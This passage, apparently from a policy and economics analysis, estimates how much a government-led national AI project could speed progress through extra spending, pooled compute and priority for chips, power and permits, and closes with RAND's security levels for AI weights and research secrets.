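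Analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). That increase alone is as large as the Apollo-sized budget.

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, uses a narrower measure and gets a smaller figure. She counts only AI-related construction, computers and networking equipment inside the United States, which came to about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, level with Apollo's peak. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, puts the capital spending of five large companies at about 2% of GDP for the same quarter. The companies' totals include spending abroad and on things other than AI, while Juniewicz counts only computer purchases above the pre-boom trend. Much of the equipment is imported (Axios, *Imports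 mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026), which lowers AI's contribution to economic growth but not the amount companies invest.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP. Private investment has therefore reached or passed Apollo's share of GDP on all of these measures.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments against spending scarce public funds on such a lucrative industry. Their financial model also suggests that more money would do little to speed it up. In the model, opening a typical 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs its owner about $543 million over the center's life, while doubling electricity prices costs $441 million. Companies therefore already have a strong incentive to pay for speed, and if they still wait, it is probably for something that money can't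 quickly buy.

### OpenAI's plan and the single national site

OpenAI alone expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Berg and Ho put the power draw of their entire national project at 7.4 GW. This comparison overstates OpenAI's relative scale, because the project's chips would more realistically need 15 to 19 GW. The project would also be on a single site, whereas OpenAI rents capacity at many.

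Comparing chips avoids the first problem. Epoch AI's figures imply that the power OpenAI needs per H100e fell by about a quarter in both 2024 and 2025, to roughly 1,100 watts. If it keeps falling at that rate, 12 GW at the end of 2027 would run about 19 million H100e, or 70% of the 27 million that Berg and Ho gave the whole project. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, so OpenAI's expansion could cost around $500 billion. The 12 GW figure is an internal forecast that OpenAI may well miss, but a government would have to meet similar deadlines with the same suppliers.

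No company is close to having 7.4 GW at one site. The largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was due to expand to about 1.4 million H100e in 2026, which would draw roughly 1 GW at 700 watts each. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Growing from 1 GW to 7.4 GW at that pace would take about 29 months. A state might reach 7.4 GW sooner, but it would gain time only if one huge site were more useful than several connected ones.

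### Packaging, memory and chip factories

The table gives a rough judgment on seven constraints. "Legal priority" means the government's power to have its orders filled first or to override obstacles.

| Constraint | Would money relax it? | Would legal priority? | How long relief takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Slowly | Only by displacing other buyers | 7 to 9 months for new tools, about 3 years for a new plant to ramp up |
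| High-bandwidth memory | Slowly | Hardly, since the main makers are Korean | Shortage expected until 2027 |
| Chip factories | Slowly, through guaranteed demand | Only by displacing other buyers | At least 14 to 20 months |
| Gas turbines | Slowly | Yes, for a favored project | 2 to 3 years for large turbines |
| Grid connections | Little | Yes, for a favored project | 1 to 3 years in most of the US |
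| Permits | No | Yes | At once on paper, with about 2 years of building to follow |
| Skilled labor | Partly, by drawing workers from other projects | No | Probably years |

The first three determine how many AI chips the world can make. A finished AI chip combines processors from a chip factory with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors working. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the two in a packaging process called CoWoS. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive on the shortage of CoWoS capacity in July. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that by September TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes were also short of capacity.

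*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market rumors that TSMC's monthly output of advanced chip packaging (CoWoS) will reach 200,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips. But equipment makers need at least seven to nine months to deliver their tools, and a new plant takes three years to ramp up, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). TSMC may also raise its packaging prices by up to 20%, though the company hasn't confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. A government that entered this market with another $244 billion would mostly push prices up further.

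High-bandwidth memory is also increasingly a binding constraint, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the computer maker Dell expects a severe memory shortage until 2027.

TSMC doesn't lack money for factories. It is investing $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and kept about 66% of its third-quarter revenue after production costs, according to Zhang's report on its October results call, *台积电法说会*. An additional factory announced on that call will start volume production in the first half of 2028, about 14 to 20 months later. TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way, but Park (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that manufacturing tools remain scarce and that the company expects supply to be even tighter in 2027. Its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year.

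Legal priority would work faster than money, but only within limits. The Defense Production Act is an American law, so the president can order Nvidia to serve the government first but has no comparable power over a factory in Taiwan. Even if TSMC cooperated fully, the gain would be modest. According to *台积电季度净利润创新高* (Zheng, 2026), smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68%. If revenue is a rough guide to capacity, giving all the phone capacity to AI would raise the output of AI chips by about 30%. The amount of new AI compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, and at that rate a 30% increase takes about three months. TSMC would also need 30% more CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and dropping phone chips would free up little of either.

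### Power, permits and labor

A state has more direct authority over electricity. Companies that can't wait for the grid install gas turbines on site, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think can save a year or more. But GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028, and buyers of large turbines wait two to three years or longer. Aschenbrenner counted on gas plants that take about two years to build, and a buyer may now wait that long for the turbine alone. A priority order could move a national project to the front of the line at an American manufacturer, but it would delay the data centers or utilities already waiting.

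Connecting to the grid is slow partly because of rules and partly because equipment takes a long time to arrive. New American power sources took an average of five years to connect in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Data centers typically wait one to three years, and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average, compared with one before the pandemic. A government could reorder the connection queue quickly, but transformers would still have to be manufactured.

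When such waits run at the same time, shortening the longest helps only until it equals the next longest. If a site has to wait 26 months for transformers and 30 months for turbines, putting it first in line for turbines saves at most four months. Speeding up permits can help more if construction can't start without them, because each month saved then lets the site open a month sooner, provided the equipment arrives in time.

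The United Arab Emirates offers a rough test of what state direction can achieve, because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center there takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation, leaving aside delays from the war in Iran. In the United States, where several utilities, regulators and landowners may have to agree, it takes about 24 months. Both estimates are uncertain, and the American one assumes a favorable state such as Texas. Still, two months is a small gain for a government with that much control. The first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, opened in 13 months without such control. In Germany it takes about 42 months, so a government with slow procedures has much more to gain from changing them.

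Skilled labor may be the hardest constraint for a state to relax. A shortage of skilled workers already lengthens the wait for transformers. Higher pay would draw electricians and engineers away from other projects, including some AI data centers. Training new workers takes years. The Defense Production Act doesn't help either, because its priority power doesn't cover employment contracts.

### Compute outside the leading laboratories

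A state doesn't have to wait for new chips if it can redirect existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ranked posts and advertisements on social networks, served cloud customers, and trained and ran smaller companies' models.

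Carnegie estimates that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute, and Epoch AI's figures give the five developers about 40% of the world total. If all of the developers' compute is on American soil and the government gave them every other AI chip in the country, their compute would grow by a factor of about 1.9. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it takes five to six months to grow by a factor of 1.9. This is a rough upper limit on what the United States could gain. The real gain would be smaller because many of the other chips, as in AI 2027, are in small clusters or do work that people depend on.

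Companies are already moving this compute to the leading laboratories without government orders. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave a faster-growing company the use of a struggling competitor's chips, which is roughly the transfer the president orders in AI 2027. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, giving other owners a reason to rent out their chips too.

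The share of compute that leading labs don't already use is also likely to shrink. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their combined share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A government that waited until 2028 would therefore have a smaller share of the world's compute left to add than one that acted in 2026.

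Once that reserve runs out, the laboratories' compute can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling it, they would need worldwide spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Another $1 trillion a year from Congress would pay for one doubling. The trillions of dollars in Aschenbrenner's scenario could extend the trend by a year or two, if factories could fill the orders.

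### If private capital retreats

The comparison so far assumes that companies keep investing, but the state could add much more if they stopped. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web. All five companies remain profitable, but they increasingly need outside money. By June they had raised $255 billion in shares and debt, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

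AI laboratories often borrow with the help of their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom, which profits from the deployment, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5%. The 2.75-percentage-point difference is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

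A government could guarantee such loans too, with the advantage that its revenue depends far less on AI. Broadcom and Google earn money from the same boom as the laboratories they support, so a slump would weaken guarantor and borrower together.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. But The Information said capital had become the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and lack the large profits of Google or Microsoft, so a shortage of capital would probably affect them first. Capital could therefore be the main bottleneck for them but not for larger companies.

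An index of chip stocks lost about a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Park attributes the October losses to calls for slower AI development, doubts about returns and funding, and fears of higher interest rates. On November 26 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts the biggest cloud companies' total exposure, including leases and guarantees, at just over $4 trillion, according to Faisal's *Bank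 of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

The companies' October plans still showed no sign of a retreat. Fitzgerald reports that Meta raised the lower end of its guidance. Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. TSMC said it had examined its customers' finances and power supply and still expected demand to exceed what it could make. However, these statements came before the November losses, and TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors. Companies also order chips and buildings far in advance, so lost confidence would probably appear first in their plans for 2027 and 2028.

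To estimate how much a backstop could matter, suppose that the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, including 30 million bought that year, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. If spending keeps growing 70% a year, the total reaches about 116 million at the end of 2027 and 263 million at the end of 2028. If spending stays flat, the world reaches the first total six or seven months late and the second about 20 months late. A state that made up the whole difference would gain up to 20 months of compute growth by the end of 2028. This is only an input speedup, but it is far larger than anything a state could gain by getting priority for chips or turbines.

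Covering the shortfall would also be extremely expensive. With worldwide spending near $1 trillion, it would take about $700 billion in the first year, nearly three times Apollo's budget, and $1.9 trillion in the second. Loan guarantees would cost less at first, but taxpayers would bear the risk that had scared investors away. The Bank of England notes that rising public debt is already reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks, and that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. A partial backstop that kept half-built data centers from going bankrupt seems more plausible, but it would save less time.

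### Crowding out

Public spending crowds out private spending when it replaces private purchases. This could happen in AI if the supply of chips is fixed. If companies plan to spend $1 trillion on chips and a government adds $244 billion, prices rise by about 24%. The government gets a fifth of the chips, companies get a fifth fewer than planned, and the total doesn't change.

State borrowing could also displace private investment by raising interest rates. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may already be pushing up real interest rates around the world. If a government borrowed hundreds of billions more for its own cluster, private companies would pay higher interest on their loans and might cancel some of their own clusters.

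The main reply is that the chip supply is fixed only in the short run. TSMC bases its expansion plans on whether its customers will have the money and electricity to use more chips. A government contract to buy chips in 2029 could persuade it to build a factory it would otherwise consider too risky. The government would have to sign early, though, because the factory TSMC announced in October 2026 won't produce anything before 2028. Situational Awareness and AI 2027 place heavy American intervention only near the end of their timelines, too late for such a contract to help.

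Public money could also go to things that every data center needs but no single company wants to pay for, such as transmission lines. The United States built an average of only 700 miles of them a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 in the previous five years. Public spending on such shared needs would crowd out little private investment, although transmission lines take years to build.

Public spending crowds out the least private investment in a slump, when factories have spare capacity and companies have stopped bidding for chips. The state would then buy compute that nobody else was about to buy. But the forecasts that include a national project assume AI is booming when the state starts the project, so companies would compete with the government for chips.

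## How much faster research goes when laboratories pool their compute

A state that can't add many chips may still gather the existing ones into one project. In AI 2027, consolidation multiplies the leading company's compute by 2.5, and Epoch AI's study of a national project assumes a factor of four or five. Such a jump is easy to convert into months of compute growth, but it is much harder to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive, because that depends on how much extra chips speed up research and how long the merger disrupts it.

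### From a jump in compute to months

Suppose that a company's compute grows by a factor of g each year and that a merger multiplies it by m overnight. The merger gains however long the company would have taken to reach the same amount alone:

months gained = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In AI 2027 the leading company's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, so m is 2.5. With g at 3.4, the formula gives 12 × 0.92 / 1.22, or about 9 months. The fourfold to fivefold gain that Berg and Ho expect is worth 12 to 14 months if compute quadruples every year.

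The same jump gains less time when compute is already growing quickly.

| Yearly growth without the merger | 2.5-fold jump | Fourfold jump | Fivefold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16 months | 24 months | 28 months |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 3.4-fold | 9 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| 4-fold | 8 months | 12 months | 14 months |

OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At those rates, the jump in compute in the AI 2027 scenario would equal eight to ten months of growth.

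The formula assumes that compute grows as fast after the merger as before, which is unlikely once one project holds half the world's chips. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year and the world total 2.25-fold, so the company's growth depends on taking a larger share each year. If a merged project stays at 50%, its gain shrinks from nine months to about five after one year, and disappears after a little over two years, when the company would have reached 50% without the merger. The project would still keep whatever it had learned in the meantime.

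### What the extra chips do

Nine months of compute growth is a speedup in one input to research, and it usually advances capability by less than nine months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper, helps explain why. It separates the chips that train models from those that run experiments and those that run AI researchers, and treats human labor and data as further inputs. A shortage of any one of these inputs can hold back the rest.

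Chips improve a model most directly when a laboratory uses them for a larger training run, but training compute accounts for only part of AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland put its share at about half. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of progress to algorithms, which leaves 20% to 40% for training compute and data together. On these estimates, nine months of compute growth would be worth about two to four and a half months of overall progress.

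The project could also use its chips to test more ideas. This speeds up the search for better algorithms, but with diminishing returns, because a sensible laboratory runs its most promising experiments first.

### Diminishing returns and the cost of merging

A common way to model diminishing returns is to make the pace of research proportional to compute raised to a power. With an exponent of 1, doubling the compute doubles the pace, but with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the compute.

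The table applies three illustrative exponents to a 2.5-fold jump when 12 months of work remain at the ordinary pace. The last two columns give the longest disruption a merger could cause before it cancelled the whole gain.

| Exponent | Pace after the jump | Time the work now takes | Longest complete halt | Longest period at half the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 9.1 months | 2.9 months | 4.7 months |
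| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 7.6 months | 4.4 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.7 | 1.9 times | 6.3 months | 5.7 months | 7.7 months |

If only six months of work remained, every duration in the table would halve. AI 2027 allows about a month for the American handover, and a delay of that length would still leave a net gain in all three rows. If the merger stopped research for six months, the result would be a net delay in every row.

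The table's figures hold only if all progress speeds up. If algorithms account for only half of it, running more experiments would save 2.7 months at an exponent of 0.5, rather than 4.4. But the project could also train a larger model. At Aschenbrenner's rates, a training run 2.5 times as large would add about 40% of a year's progress. Doing both would save about six months, before subtracting the time needed to merge the companies and train the larger model. This estimate is generous because it counts the full 2.5-fold increase in compute for both uses at once.

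### Where the exponents come from

The polls in AI 2027's takeoff supplement imply low exponents. Kokotajlo and Lifland polled six safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute, which implies an exponent of 0.22. With ten times their current compute, the median answer was 1.18 times their current speed, an exponent of 0.07. The second exponent is more relevant to a merger, which would give researchers more compute.

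Published models tend to use higher values. Kwa (2026), in a METR note on research at Anthropic, cites a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research is roughly

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

At that exponent, tripling a laboratory's compute raises its research input by a factor of about 1.6.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead estimates the exponents from spending. Across research in general, about 70% of research and development spending goes to labor, which suggests an exponent of 0.7 for thinking and leaves 0.3 for everything else. AI laboratories depend more on expensive equipment, so their exponent on compute is probably higher than 0.3.

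| Basis | Exponent on compute | Months saved out of 12 by a 2.5-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| Six safety researchers, asked about ten times more compute | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Twitter poll of 185 people, same question | 0.08 to 0.30 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Labor's share of research spending | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for frontier laboratories | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Greenblatt's suggestion, cited by Kwa | 0.45 | 4.1 |
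| METR's simpler timelines model | 0.5 to 0.9 | 4.4 to 6.7 |

None of these values comes from changing a laboratory's compute and measuring what happened. The polls also probably understate how much frontier research depends on chips. An exponent between 0.3 and 0.5 seems most reasonable, which would mean that pooling cuts roughly three to four and a half months from a year of work.

The quality of the researchers may matter more than an increase in compute of this size. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked eight current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff to compare two versions of their company with the same chips, one where everyone was as good as the best employee and one where everyone was as good as the median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the company with the better staff. A merger that drove away many of the best researchers could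 easily slow research more than the extra compute sped it up.

### Steps that cannot run side by side

Some research steps gain nothing from more chips. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl formulated for programs running on several processors, shows how much such steps limit the total. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

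times as fast. Suppose that researchers spend 40% of their time waiting for chips, and that 2.5 times as many chips shorten the wait by the same factor. Twelve months of work then takes 9.1 months, the same as with an exponent of 0.3. But even unlimited chips could not bring the total below 7.2 months, whereas a constant exponent sets no lower limit.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI already makes engineering work in laboratories 1.6 times as fast, but makes AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

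Critics of AI 2027 have argued from Amdahl's law that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply by imagining an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. Even if carrying them out took half of researchers' time, much better choices could more than double the pace of research, because researchers would learn more from each experiment.

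This reply works if progress equals the number of experiments multiplied by the value of each. But AI research also involves collecting data, judging answers that aren't clearly right or wrong, and keeping large training runs going. Better experiments can't make up for delays in all of these. A defender of AI 2027 could answer that its superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at the whole job, which would leave compute as the main limit. Either way, the argument gives little support to pooling, because extra chips don't improve the choice of experiments.

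In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), by Epoch AI's head of economics, Phil Trammell, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, resources such as chips and researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide and coordinate the work. Software that lets many AI agents work together on one project is an example of this technology. When the technology is the scarcer of the two, more chips and researchers add nothing to research effort until it improves.

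Trammell describes two bottlenecks. The first is serial depth, meaning that many of an experiment's calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but finishing a single experiment much sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is coordination, since researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AIs doing research may coordinate more easily than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time improvement.

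Trammell thinks a shortage of resources has usually held research back more than a lack of ways to divide the work. If that is still true, a merger of today's laboratories would probably stay below the limit on how far research can be usefully divided. He points out that hardly anyone has measured this limit, and proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

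Economic models often represent the loss from working in parallel with an exponent, λ, on the whole research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithms improve as

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of existing algorithms, and φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as A rises. K is research compute, L is labor, and θ is a constant. The function F combines compute and labor into research effort, and doubling both doubles that effort.

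The speedup therefore depends on whether a merger brings people as well as chips. If the project gets 2.5 times as many of both, its pace is multiplied by 2.5^λ. If it gets only the chips, the exponent is λ multiplied by the weight of compute in F. With λ at 0.7 and a weight of 0.45, for example, that exponent is about 0.3, and the merger saves 2.9 months out of 12, compared with 5.7 if it also brings people.

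Merging research teams could speed up work largely by ending duplication. Trammell observes that a second discovery of the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. Rival companies probably make many such discoveries in secret. Putting their chips under one owner doesn't end the duplication unless the teams also share their results and divide the questions among themselves, which a government can't bring about just by signing an order. There is also less duplication to end if ideas already spread through publications and departing staff.

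Larger jumps need preparatory training runs, which have to be done one after another. This hardly matters for a 2.5-fold jump, which is less than a year of ordinary growth. Berg and Ho's training run, however, is about 500 times the size of the largest before it. If a project could safely increase the size of its runs at most tenfold at a time, it would need three steps to reach that size, and three 100-day runs would take about ten months. The smaller runs could be shorter, but even a few months of preparation would use up much of a one-year gain.

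### When AI already speeds up research

The savings estimated so far assume the ordinary pace of research, but that pace has risen. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

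The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which might have shown more directly how much Anthropic's research depends on compute.

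Kwa's calculation from July gives a similar result by a different method. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. After allowing for longer code and code of little value, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labor, research overall would go about 1.7 times as fast.

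Pooling saves less time when research is already moving faster. Suppose that 12 months of work remain at the old pace and AI doubles the pace, cutting the work to six months. With an exponent of 0.5, a 2.5-fold jump in compute then saves 2.2 months rather than 4.4. At AI 2027's multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, the same work would take about two weeks, and pooling would save five days. Negotiating the merger, moving the hardware and vetting the staff would probably still take almost as long as before.

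The conversion formula does not reflect this change. AI has not made chip factories twice as fast, so a 2.5-fold jump still equals eight to ten months of compute growth. But if progress is twice as fast while compute grows at the old rate, algorithms must be contributing a larger share of progress. If training compute used to account for half of progress, it now accounts for a quarter. A jump equal to nine months of compute growth then yields a little over two months of progress, down from four and a half.

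Data from OpenAI appear to show an even sharper acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 of the company's models, with only pretraining, predict unseen text from its own code. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

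A forum user, gw, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to be speeding up research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problems and used its accumulated ideas and spare compute all at once. If gw is right, the sudden release of compute in a merger might cause a similar burst, with several months of steep improvement before a return to the earlier trend. But OpenAI's burst would also have drawn on two years of stored-up research, so it would overstate what chips alone can achieve.

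### When AI labor is abundant

Pooling could become more valuable as AI improves. If millions of AI systems doing research produce more ideas than a laboratory can test, compute for experiments becomes the main bottleneck, which pooling would relieve.

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a survey that gives this argument some support. In March 2024, five current and former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labor, but on average they estimated that progress would be only about five times as fast, with answers ranging from 1.5 to 20, presumably because a shortage of chips would leave much of the extra labor idle.

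Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect the returns to concentrated compute to rise. If a company today gave its best team all of its compute instead of a fifth, they guess that the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit partly idle while people wrote code. With superhuman coders, the next experiment could start almost as soon as the last one ended, and the team might work about five times as fast. The exponent for that one project would rise from about 0.25 to 1.

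How much pooling compute speeds up research depends on how well compute and labor can substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input largely makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 0, the inputs work like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. In their basic model σ is 2.58, so labor and compute replace each other easily. Their other model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of the largest AI models. This model gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

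The data aren't enough to tell which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used one report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was always a third of training compute. They warn that this could badly distort the second model, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

Their two estimates are still useful as the ends of a range. The table shows how many months a 2.5-fold increase in experiment compute would save on work that takes 12 months at the starting pace. The calculation gives labor and compute equal weight at the start and ignores any loss from working in parallel.

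| Research labor | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 10 times as much | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 100 times as much | Less than 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

More labor increases these savings by making each extra chip more useful, but reduces them by shortening the work that remains. The two effects cancel exactly at σ = 0.5, so abundant AI labor raises the number of months saved only if σ is below 0.5, that is, if researchers can do very little to work around a shortage of chips.

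*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes such a strong dependence on experiments as possible, although its model leaves experiments out. METR's findings at Anthropic count against the extreme case. If labor could not replace compute at all and chips were already scarce, AI could not have sped up research much without faster growth in compute, but it apparently has. The findings don't rule out a bottleneck later, when there is far more AI labor, and human labor may have been the scarcer input until recently. AI that designs better experiments could also relieve a shortage of chips in a way that σ doesn't capture.

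Pooling compute also adds research labor, because AI researchers run on chips. A merged project could run 2.5 times as many experiments and 2.5 times as many AI researchers. Once AI does nearly all the work, both inputs in F therefore grow together, and the exponent on compute rises to λ, whatever the value of σ. But even with no loss from working in parallel, the short time remaining limits how much a merger can save. At σ = 1 and with ten times the starting labor, the remaining work takes 3.8 months without a merger and 1.5 months with one, so a merger that halted research for ten weeks would save no time.

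## Whether secrecy and race pressure save time or cost it

In scenario forecasts, a government that takes charge of AI development usually also tightens security and races a rival state. The estimates of the speedup from pooling compute leave out both effects. Strict security probably slows the leader, but it can slow a rival much more if that rival relies on stolen work. Race pressure could make advanced AI arrive earlier or later. In AI 2027, most of the time saved by racing comes from skipping safety work.

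### RAND's five security levels

AI 2027 measures security on a scale from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts about how to stop attackers from stealing a model's weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a laboratory could probably stop. The attackers' resources in the table come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's security supplement.

| Level | Attackers | Their resources | Examples of what the level requires |
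|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days | Strong passwords, disk encryption |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people | Few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
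| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was impossible at the time and would likely require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

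Ideas are harder to protect than weights because researchers carry them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the five levels to research secrets. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 divides research into formal compartments, whose members may share sensitive information only with people cleared for the same compartment.

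At level 4, researchers work on networks with no outside connection and can't use AI coding assistants that run elsewhere. They can work remotely only from approved locations, and must report personal relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. Level 5 bans remote work on the secrets and may require researchers to live on site. Nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The buildings need shielding so that spies can't pick up stray signals from the equipment.

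### What security costs research

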